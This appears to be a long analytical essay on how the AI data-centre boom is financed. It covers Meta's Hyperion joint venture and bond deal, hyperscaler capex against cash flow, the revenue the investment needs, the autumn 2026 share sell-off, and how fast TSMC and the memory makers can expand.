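BloombergNEF, an energy research firm that models electricity demand from chip supply, gives a lower estimate. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports its forecast that American data centres will need about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033. At a constant growth rate between those years, demand would reach about 170 GW in 2032. The country had about 50 GW of capacity when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his March draft, so the forecast implies adding roughly 120 GW, a third less than his 183 GW. With 120 GW added and the same spending on later projects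 as in his estimate, investment would average about 2.6 percent of GDP. The comparison is imperfect because data centres rarely draw their full capacity.

An average of 3.6 percent of GDP also requires much higher spending in the later years, because the early years fall well short of it. If spending is $300 billion in 2025 and matches Goldman Sachs' $581 billion in 2026, about $9.4 trillion of the $10.3 trillion remains for 2027 to 2032. That is 4.1 percent of GDP a year, assuming nominal GDP grows 5 percent annually. If Goldman Sachs is also right about 2027 and 2028, spending would have to average about 4.7 percent of GDP from 2029 to 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh's total includes some power infrastructure and non-AI computing that Goldman Sachs leaves out, so the true gap between the forecasts is somewhat smaller.

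Spending would have to grow about 28 percent a year from Goldman Sachs' figure for 2028 to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's total, ending at roughly 6 percent of GDP in 2032. That is well under half the hyperscalers' growth rate in 2025, but the growth would start from US spending of almost $1 trillion a year.

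## Meta's Hyperion campus and who pays for the build-out

The hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres out of their own profits. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capex will for the first time exceed their combined operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses bring in before they pay for new buildings and equipment. To keep building at this rate, the companies need outside funding. Hyperion, a data centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a well-documented example of how they get it.

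### How Meta financed Hyperion

The original plan was for a campus of about 2 GW. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's average of $41 billion per gigawatt, a finished 2 GW campus would cost $82 billion, including $56 billion for computing equipment. The outside investors are therefore paying for about a third of Hyperion, and Meta has to pay for the chips separately.

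In October 2025 Meta transferred the land and the unfinished buildings to a new joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took 80 percent and Meta kept 20 percent. The funds paid about $7 billion into the venture, which paid about $3 billion to Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh, however, gives the price of the 80 percent stake as about $2.5 billion. The two figures could both be correct if Blue Owl's funds borrowed most of their $7 billion, and Meta said in its announcement that debt would supply part of it.

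Beignet, the separate company behind the project, raised the debt by selling $27 billion of bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this the largest single issue of investment-grade corporate debt (debt that rating agencies think is unlikely to default) in American history. The asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock were among the buyers, and BlackRock took more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Debt equals about 90 percent of the project's $30 billion in assets, compared with 25 percent for Meta as a whole at the end of 2025.

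Lenders accepted so much debt because of Meta's leases and its guarantee on the campus's value. Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029, when it expects the site to open, on four-year leases that it can renew until the bonds mature in 2049. Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.3 billion. A four-year lease would not normally support a twenty-year bond, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If it leaves within the first 16 years and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the amount by which the campus's value has fallen below a guaranteed minimum. The minimum starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

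Suppose Meta leaves after eight years. By then the guaranteed minimum has fallen to $20 billion, Beignet still owes $18 billion, and the campus would sell for $12 billion. Meta pays the $8 billion difference between the guaranteed minimum and the sale price. The lenders recover their $18 billion, and the owners share the remaining $2 billion. Without the guarantee, the owners would lose everything and the lenders would lose $6 billion.

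Most of the loss from an early exit would thus fall on Meta. The lenders would lose money mainly if Meta could not pay, so Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself. But Meta is most likely to leave when demand for compute is weak. An empty data centre would then be worth little, so the guarantee would cost Meta the most when its own business might be struggling.

Meta also took on much of the construction risk. It must cover costs above 105 percent of the budget and pay rent even if the buildings are late, according to *Study*, from the personal investment newsletter findvalue23.

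### Why Meta pays extra to rent

Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds. He estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through higher rent. findvalue23 calculates $6.5 billion by assuming that the full $27 billion stays outstanding until 2049. The cost is lower if Beignet repays the debt gradually.

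In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this protects its credit rating and, more importantly, its share price, because investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company that needs few physical assets. Accounting rules let Meta leave both the later leases and the guarantee off the balance sheet, although it will certainly owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh called this gap a "probability vacuum" in the interview that 许 translated.

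Meta discloses the arrangement, so a careful investor can find it, but the size of the obligation is hard to judge. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, marked the decision to leave the venture out of Meta's accounts as a "key audit matter", according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated* (2026). Auditors use that label for especially difficult or important judgments, and it does not mean that they found an error.

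In July 2026 Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, with $14 billion of development costs, $12.5 billion of debt and a guarantee of about $13 billion (Meta, 2026). The ownership split and lease length are the same as for Hyperion. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Meta enlarged Hyperion to 5 GW and $50 billion in the same month. That is only $10 billion per gigawatt, so it almost certainly excludes the chips. With them, the campus would cost around $200 billion.

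### From profits to borrowing

Meta's recent results show why it wants partners. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow (operating cash flow less capex) fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Operating cash flow therefore grew by about 9 percent while capex grew by 80 percent. Meta's debt also rose from about $59 billion at the end of March to $83.7 billion at the end of June. The June figure comes from Longport, a brokerage site.

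The table extends the same arithmetic to all the hyperscalers. Capex and operating cash flow both start at about $800 billion in 2026. The 2027 capex figure, $1.2 trillion, is a forecast that Gerut quotes from Melissa Otto of S&P Global. The 20 percent annual growth in operating cash flow is an assumption.

| Year | Capex, $ billion | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Gap, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
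| 2026 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 2027 | 1,200 | 960 | 240 |
| 2028, if capex grows 30 percent | 1,560 | 1,150 | 410 |
| 2028, if capex grows 70 percent | 2,040 | 1,150 | 890 |

The gap would be larger if it included the companies' dividends and share buybacks. If capex grew 50 percent in 2027, as forecast, and 70 percent in 2028, the companies would go from funding their capex themselves to needing almost $900 billion of outside money within two years.

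The simplest way for the hyperscalers to raise the money is to sell bonds, which adds to their reported debt. A lease has much the same economic effect, because someone else borrows to build the data centre and the tenant's rent repays the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that the hyperscalers have signed leases worth about $970 billion, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets. That is somewhat more than one year's operating cash flow, but the payments are spread over many years, so the hyperscalers can probably afford it. A smaller data centre company with the same ratio of commitments to cash flow would also have to worry about losing its only tenant.

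Private credit means loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold until repayment. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimated that outstanding private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing a decade earlier to more than $200 billion, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Loans to these companies made up almost 8 percent of private credit, but only about 5 percent of the average fund's lending.

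Morgan Stanley expected a faster shift. In 2025 it estimated that the hyperscalers would need $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with more than half coming from outside funding. About $1.15 trillion would be debt, made up of $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate bonds and $150 billion of structured finance, in which banks package loans or leases and sell claims on them to investors. The total already looks too low, because the hyperscalers' capex for 2025 to 2027 alone now comes to about $2.4 trillion. The bond figure also looks low, because Meta's debt grew by about $25 billion in one quarter, an eighth of what Morgan Stanley expected the whole sector to raise from bonds in four years.

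Nobody has a reliable total for the debt. 许 reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that about $1.4 trillion is already outstanding in structures of this kind, with banks holding roughly half. That is more than Morgan Stanley expected for the entire four years, so the estimate probably includes a wider set of borrowers.

### Saving, investment and crowding out

Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion. That is about 11 percent of total private fixed investment and roughly a tenth of gross national saving, which is what households, companies and governments save before subtracting depreciation. If AI investment reached the 3.6 percent of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, it would equal about a fifth of each. AI companies can also draw on foreign saving, which flows into the United States at about 3 to 4 percent of GDP a year.

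Corporate borrowing is a smaller source of funds. American companies sell roughly $2 trillion of bonds a year, but much of this replaces older debt. The total owed by companies outside finance normally grows by about $500 billion a year. The table's $240 billion gap for 2027 is about half of that, and its $890 billion gap for 2028 is well above it. In 2028, investors would have to buy far more corporate debt than usual or sell other assets to make room for it.

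When AI companies borrow more, interest rates may rise until some house builders or manufacturers give up projects that would have been worthwhile at the old rate. Economists call this crowding out. Capex funded from profits can have a similar effect, because a hyperscaler that stops buying back shares leaves its shareholders with less cash to invest elsewhere.

A common estimate from research on government deficits is that extra borrowing of 1 percent of GDP, if investors expect it to last, raises long-term interest rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. By that rough guide, the 2027 gap of about 0.7 percent of GDP would add less than 0.2 points, and the 2028 gap of about 2.6 percent would add a little over 0.6. On a $400,000 mortgage, 0.6 points is about $2,400 a year in extra interest at first, enough to put off some buyers but not to stop house building.

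There is some evidence that crowding out has begun. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) describes the boom as raising growth while putting pressure on capital markets. Carpinelli and colleagues found a fall in housing and business-structure investment in 2025, and higher interest rates would hurt these kinds of investment most. But interest rates also respond to inflation and government borrowing, so the AI boom may not be the cause.

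Evidence from lenders mostly points the other way. The price of Beignet's bonds rose by about 10 percent after the sale, according to findvalue23, which suggests that investors wanted more of them than they could get. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other companies 6.1. If lenders had been growing less willing to take on AI debt, the difference should have been larger. Crowding out could still have occurred, because it would raise the benchmark rate for all borrowers. That effect was probably small up to 2026, while the hyperscalers could still cover most of their capex themselves.

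### How much revenue $1 trillion needs

Lenders and shareholders will keep paying only if they expect customers to pay in the end. The revenue needed depends on how long the assets last and what return investors require. If a dollar of investment lasts *N* years and investors want a yearly return *r*, the asset has to earn

r / (1 − (1+r)^−N)

each year. The formula is the same as for a mortgage, with equal payments that cover both interest and repayment.

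By Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, $1 trillion of AI investment buys about $680 billion of computing equipment and $320 billion of buildings and power infrastructure. To return 10 percent a year, equipment that lasts five years has to earn 26.4 percent of its cost each year, or $179 billion. Buildings and infrastructure that last thirty years have to earn 10.6 percent, or $34 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of running costs adds about $24 billion, bringing the total to $237 billion a year.

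| Life of the computing equipment | Yearly revenue with no return, $ billion | With a 10 percent return, $ billion | With a 15 percent return, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 261 | 331 | 371 |
| 5 years | 171 | 237 | 276 |
| 7 years | 132 | 198 | 236 |

How long the equipment lasts matters at least as much as the return. In January 2025, Meta decided to assume that certain servers last 5.5 years, which cut its reported depreciation (the yearly charge for assets losing value) by about $2.9 billion for that year. Assuming a longer life raised Meta's reported profits but didn't change how long the servers will stay useful.

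The table also assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year. If compute per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, and rents fall to match, a chip earns about a third less each year. Investors who want a 10 percent return over five years would then need about $375 billion in the first year, falling to about $120 billion in the fifth. Rents had not fallen like that by August 2026, when Goldman Sachs found them near the top of their recent range. But an investor who opens a data centre just before such a fall could lose a lot of money.

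At current rents, the owners of chips should do well. Carpinelli and colleagues describe racks that cost $4.5 million and quote list prices above $10 per chip per hour. Revenue of 23.7 percent of the racks' cost requires about $1.70 per chip per hour if customers use every chip all the time, so a data centre could cover its costs even with large discounts and some idle chips.

But the main renters are AI developers, who need enough money to pay the rent. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026.

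That $100 billion is well below the $237 billion a year that worldwide AI investment in 2026 alone, about $1 trillion, will eventually need. Developers also pay salaries and other costs, so if they spent 70 percent of their revenue on compute, customers would have to pay them about $340 billion a year.

Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic can earn some of the revenue needed to pay for the build-out. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services, and Meta uses AI to choose posts and target advertisements. Meta's revenue was about $13 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an annual rate of more than $50 billion, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from AI. The total should exclude cloud companies' sales to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two developers pay for those services from their own revenue or with money from investors.

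If the industry invested $1 trillion a year for five years, it would then have five years' worth of equipment in use and would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year, roughly 1 percent of world output. For OpenAI and Anthropic to earn all of it, their combined revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year for five years. AI companies have recently grown much faster than that, but few companies of any kind have sustained that rate from such a high starting point.

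### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In the autumn, investors became less willing to assume such growth. On 14 September Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were separating companies that depend on ever-rising capex from companies that could profit by cutting it.

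By the end of October the hyperscalers' shares were falling too. Five technology companies had told investors they might spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, and fears about that spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, by $1 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

The largest fall came on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 4.4 percent, and the Nasdaq Composite entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent peak, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Makers of chips and networking equipment were among the worst hit. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic,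 2026) describes investors as anticipating a premature end to the boom. The fall therefore reflected doubts about whether companies would be allowed to build data centres as much as doubts about how to pay for them.

Share prices have not recovered. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, the financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite was slightly lower than after the November fall, according to the news agency Xinhua.

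The companies have not visibly changed their plans. In October Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capex from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep spending. All of these statements came before the fall of 5 November. No hyperscaler is known to have announced a large cut since, but most will not present detailed plans for 2027 until they report results early in the new year.

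Lower share prices affect some builders more than others. Microsoft can pay for most of its data centres without selling any shares. A developer that still loses money has to raise more from investors each year, and at a lower valuation it must give up a larger part of the company for the same sum.

### Steady growth or a sudden stop

Optimists can point out that revenue has grown faster than skilled forecasters expected, that rents for chips are high, and that the companies guaranteeing much of the debt are among the most profitable in the world. Van Nieuwerburgh accepts that strong demand could keep data centres full and lenders safe, and he thinks it would be premature to call the boom a threat to the financial system.

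He worries about timing. In Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, he says that "we get overexcited and accrue too much debt", and that many investments then fail even if the technology proves valuable. The telecommunications companies of the 1990s failed this way. If debt funds 90 percent of a project, a 10 percent fall in the project's value eliminates the owners' entire investment. Based on the figures in 许's article, Hyperion's income should be about 1.15 times its debt payments, so it could not pay in full if its income fell by more than about 13 percent. Meta's lease and guarantee protect Hyperion from that, but many other projects have financially weaker tenants.

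Some borrowers now use the chips as collateral. Suppose a lender advances 80 percent of the price of new chips and the borrower repays it evenly over six years. After three years the borrower still owes 40 percent of the original price. If compute per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year, equally powerful new chips cost only 30 percent of that price, so the lender cannot expect to recover the remaining 40 percent by selling the old ones.

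Aldasoro and colleagues see another warning in the prices of debt and shares. Lenders treat AI companies as ordinary borrowers, while shareholders expect extraordinary profits, and the paper suggests that one of the two groups may be mistaken. But they could both be right, because a lender receives the same interest whether a company does well or spectacularly well. A company with an average risk of default and a small chance of enormous profits could borrow at ordinary interest rates and still have expensive shares.

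A sudden stop would matter beyond the AI industry. In the earlier investment booms that Aldasoro and colleagues examined, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after the boom than during it. The largest slowdown followed the American technology boom of the 1990s, even though that boom was small relative to GDP.

The hyperscalers could cut back quickly. At the end of March 2026, Meta had about $238 billion of non-cancelable contracts, but only about $48 billion of that, roughly a third of its planned capex for 2026, was due in 2027. It had also signed leases worth $183 billion that had not yet begun, but those payments will run for many years. A fall in expected revenue could therefore reduce chip orders within a few quarters, long before the hyperscalers risked running out of money.

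## How fast TSMC and the memory makers can expand

The hyperscalers could cut their chip orders within a few quarters, but their suppliers cannot raise output nearly as quickly. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced processors. In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it takes more than five years to develop a new chip technology, build the capacity and reach high-volume production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He called the gap between demand and supply "very big". In October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, 2026).

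### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but have no factories. TSMC makes the chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask to print one layer of the circuit. Other machines etch the pattern and add material, and the process repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer spends months in the factory. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

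Chip makers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres (nm). The number is now mostly a label, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC's three newest generations, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, accounted for 69 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

AI chips take up a lot of space on a wafer. A wafer holds about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, compared with about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. Each of Nvidia's recent designs joins two large chips, so it takes up as much of the wafer as about twenty phone processors.

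The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of chips with wires running vertically through it. The chips are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

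In the last main step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its method CoWoS and does most of this work itself. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method from Intel, because chips that Intel packages can still come from TSMC's wafers. He also reported shortages of testing machines and of power-management chips, which come from much older production lines.

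An AI chip needs all of these steps, so the step with the least capacity limits output. If the packaging lines are full, making more wafers only adds to the stock of unfinished chips. TSMC therefore moves money between steps during the year to buy tools for whichever one is limiting output.

### Sales and capacity

World chip sales rose from $204 billion in 2000 to $628 billion in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group. That is 4.8 percent a year, close to the growth of nominal GDP. Park reports that TSMC's capacity has historically grown at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. For most of this century, then, the industry expanded at a pace that a slow-growing economy could easily support.

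In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its sales of AI accelerators, the main processors in AI servers, would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That rate would multiply sales nine- or tenfold in five years. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, would not give a new number but said growth would be stronger than the January forecast.

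TSMC also raised its forecast for total sales growth in 2026, from about 30 percent in January to slightly above 40 percent in July. It raised the forecast again in October, to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

TSMC's wafer output is growing quickly at the newest generations. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that put the company's 3 nm output at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. In the same reports, 2 nm output rises from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2027.

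ASML's third-quarter sales were 55 percent higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales*, 2026). The company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026).

| Measure | Unit | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| World chip sales, 2000–2024 | Dollars | 5 |
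| TSMC's total capacity, historical | Wafers | Mid-to-high single digits |
| TSMC's total sales, 2026 | Dollars | 44 |
| TSMC's AI accelerator sales, 2024–2029 | Dollars | Mid-to-high 50s |
| TSMC's 3 nm output, end of 2025 to end of 2026 | Wafers | 44 |
| ASML's sales, third quarter of 2026 | Euros | 55 |
| ASML's planned capacity, 2027 | Machines | 30 |

The 3 nm figure overstates how much new capacity TSMC is adding, because some of the 3 nm capacity comes from converting 5 nm tools. The hyperscalers' capital spending is forecast to grow 98 percent in 2026, faster than anything in the table.

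### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

TSMC and the memory makers can increase AI chip output fastest by making fewer other chips. The same 3 nm line can produce phone or AI processors, and a memory plant can shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Switching takes months, while building a new plant takes years.

Shifting existing capacity to AI can raise AI output only until AI uses all of it. If AI uses a share *a* of capacity, giving it the rest multiplies its output by 1/*a*. Without new factories, output can therefore grow tenfold from a share of 10 percent, but only double from a share of 50 percent.

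TSMC can no longer shift much capacity to AI from other products. High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of its third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21 percent, according to a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call published by Wallstreetcn. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, switching all smartphone production to high-performance chips would raise their output by only 31 percent. AI chip output could grow somewhat more than that, because the high-performance category also includes PC processors and ordinary server chips, whose capacity could be switched to AI.

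Total capacity grows while manufacturers switch production to AI, so AI's use can keep growing faster than capacity for longer. The formula for a sector's rising share of GDP also gives the time until AI uses all the capacity. AI's share of memory is about half. If AI's use grows 60 percent a year and total capacity grows 20 percent, AI will need all memory capacity after ln(1/0.5) / ln(1.60/1.20), or 2.4 years. In the table, total capacity starts at 100.

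| Years from now | Total memory capacity | AI's use | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 144 | 128 | 16 |
| 3 | 173 | 205 | None |

Other buyers would lose a fifth of their memory supply in the first year and more than half of what remains in the second. AI's growth would have to slow before the third year, even if AI companies could outbid every phone maker.

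### The memory shortage of 2026

The first year of that table looks a lot like 2026. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026. It expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent that year and to fall again in 2027.

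Memory makers had committed their 2026 output before the year began. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already reserved all the memory it would make in 2026. Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. The same month it announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers.

HBM makes the shortage worse because each extra gigabyte uses wafers that could have produced about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. AI servers also use a great deal of ordinary DRAM, which leaves less for phones and PCs.

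Cheap phones are affected most, because memory is a larger part of their cost and their buyers are the least able to pay more. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Some of that drop will come from phones whose prices rise above $200, and the rest from phones that won't be sold at all. Losing cheap models also raises the average price by itself, so the 29 percent increase overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone.

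TSMC's Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, and in October the company was still planning cautiously for 2027 because of them. But its smartphone revenue grew 10 percent from the second quarter to the third, when phone makers stock up for new models. Makers of expensive phones can still buy processors, so displacement has gone further in memory than in processors.

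### New plants

After 2027, most of the growth has to come from new factories. TSMC has nearly 20 under construction, and it plans 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. It used to stop adding capacity for a chip generation once it reached a target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. These are the dates when the new 3 nm capacity is due to start volume production, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript.

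| New 3 nm plant | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second addition | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

TSMC announced the second Tainan addition in October 2026, so even an experienced builder on a familiar site needs at least about fifteen months to add capacity for a technology it already makes. The Arizona plant's building was complete by October, but TSMC still needed most of a year to install the machines and start production.

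TSMC expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, while 정 reports a 22 percent increase in monthly output for the first half of the year. Both can be true because production was still building up during 2026. A line that climbs steadily from almost nothing to 90,000 wafers a month averages about 45,000 over the year, so holding at 90,000 would double its output the next year.

Memory makers are on a similar timetable. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027 and supply from a New York site around 2030. SK Hynix aimed to open the first plant of its Yongin complex in 2027, and Samsung planned to start a new line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. None of these projects could relieve the shortage in 2026.

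Packaging can expand faster than wafer production because it needs less expensive equipment. TSMC may raise CoWoS output to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, according to 정. Industry estimates for the end of 2025 were around 75,000, so this would mean growth of about 50 percent a year. The number of finished packages will grow more slowly if each one gets larger. TSMC now makes packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing ones nine and fourteen times that size.

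These factories need machines from ASML, which entered 2026 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than its €32.7 billion of sales in 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that ASML's planned capacity will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that the company is looking into a further expansion. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

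Chip makers can expand even in a year when ASML's production does not grow, because new machines add to those already in factories. Suppose the EUV machines in use equal six years of ASML's current production. Constant production would add 17 percent to the stock in the first year. If ASML instead raises production by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, the stock grows 22 percent in the first year and 23 percent in the second. Upgrades to installed machines also add capacity, and that business did surprisingly well in the third quarter. But newer chips tend to need more EUV layers, so each wafer takes more machine time.

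Based on these figures, advanced wafer capacity could grow by perhaps 25 percent a year. If AI's share of that capacity also rises from 50 to 80 percent over three years, the number of wafers used for AI grows 46 percent a year. If better designs also give 30 percent more compute per wafer each year, annual production of AI compute grows 90 percent a year. Once AI's share stops rising, that growth falls to about 63 percent a year.

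Both rates are below the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2024, though well above what an economy growing 3 percent a year normally produces. The calculation could be too pessimistic if AI's share of advanced wafers is well below 50 percent, or if designers find ways to get more useful work from each wafer.

### Why suppliers build cautiously

Wei told analysts that each customer gives him an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If five cloud companies each expect to win a third of the market, for example, building enough factories to meet all five forecasts would create far too much capacity. Some buyers also order more than they need during a shortage because they expect to receive only part of what they order.

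TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks whether the data centres are being built, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect American construction sites and power supplies. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

Memory makers went through a slump when demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic boom. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, or about $6 billion, in 2023. A memory plant costs nearly as much to own when idle as when busy, so makers keep selling into a falling market as long as the price covers materials and power.

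A hypothetical plant costs $20 billion and runs for five years. It earns $8 billion a year after operating costs if the AI boom continues, and $2 billion if it doesn't. At a required return of 10 percent, those earnings are worth $30.3 billion today in the first case and $7.6 billion in the second. The plant is worth building only if the chance of the boom continuing is above 55 percent.

A prepayment makes it worthwhile to build the plant at a lower chance of a continuing boom. If a customer deposits $6 billion, the money counts towards its purchases, but the plant's owner keeps it if the customer doesn't buy. Ignoring interest on the deposit, the plant is then worth $13.6 billion in the bad case, and the owner should build if the chance of a continuing boom is above 38 percent. A long contract with a fixed minimum purchase works the same way, provided the customer can pay when demand is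 weak. A contract with Microsoft therefore gives a chip maker more reason to expand than one with a developer that still depends on new investors.

Memory makers also have reason to worry that expanding will lower prices. A company that sells 33 of the industry's 100 units at $10 each takes in $330. If it adds ten units and the price falls by a fifth, it sells 43 at $8 and takes in $344, hardly enough to pay for a 30 percent larger business. If a rival adds the ten units instead, the first company's revenue falls to $264. Each of the three large producers would therefore like the others to hold back, but can't count on them to do so.

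Fear of rivals is also pushing TSMC to build. Wei said in October that it did not intend to leave business to others. Intel and Samsung want its customers, and Elon Musk is planning a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC runs the plant.

In July, TSMC raised its planned capex for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes. In October it raised its sales forecast but left the capex range unchanged, which is weak evidence of caution because little of the year remained and machines were scarce. Wallstreetcn reports an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Those figures imply growth of 21 to 45 percent from the middle of the 2026 range. At the upper end, TSMC's investment would grow about as fast as Wachter and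 Wachter expect the hyperscalers' capex to grow that year.

### Higher prices and more chips

Part of the growth in spending covers higher prices and adds no chips. In July, Wei said TSMC's budget was larger because customers wanted more capacity and tools had become more expensive. If spending grows at a rate *g* and prices at *q*, the quantity purchased grows by a factor of (1+*g*)/(1+*q*).

If TSMC's capacity grew 8 percent in 2026, near the top of its historical range, its 44 percent sales growth means 33 percent more revenue per wafer of capacity. Much of that increase reflects real improvement, because a 2 nm wafer holds more transistors than a 5 nm one and TSMC also sells more packaging. Fuller factories account for some of the increase, and higher prices for the rest. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the October call left suppliers with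 the impression that TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power. However, Wei said in July that he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers could not survive it.

Memory makers have been less restrained in their pricing. Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, compared with 68 percent at TSMC. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so at 86 percent, chips that cost $14 to make sell for $100. At 40 percent, the same chips would sell for about $23, so if production costs haven't changed, a rise in the margin from 40 to 86 percent means the price has more than quadrupled.

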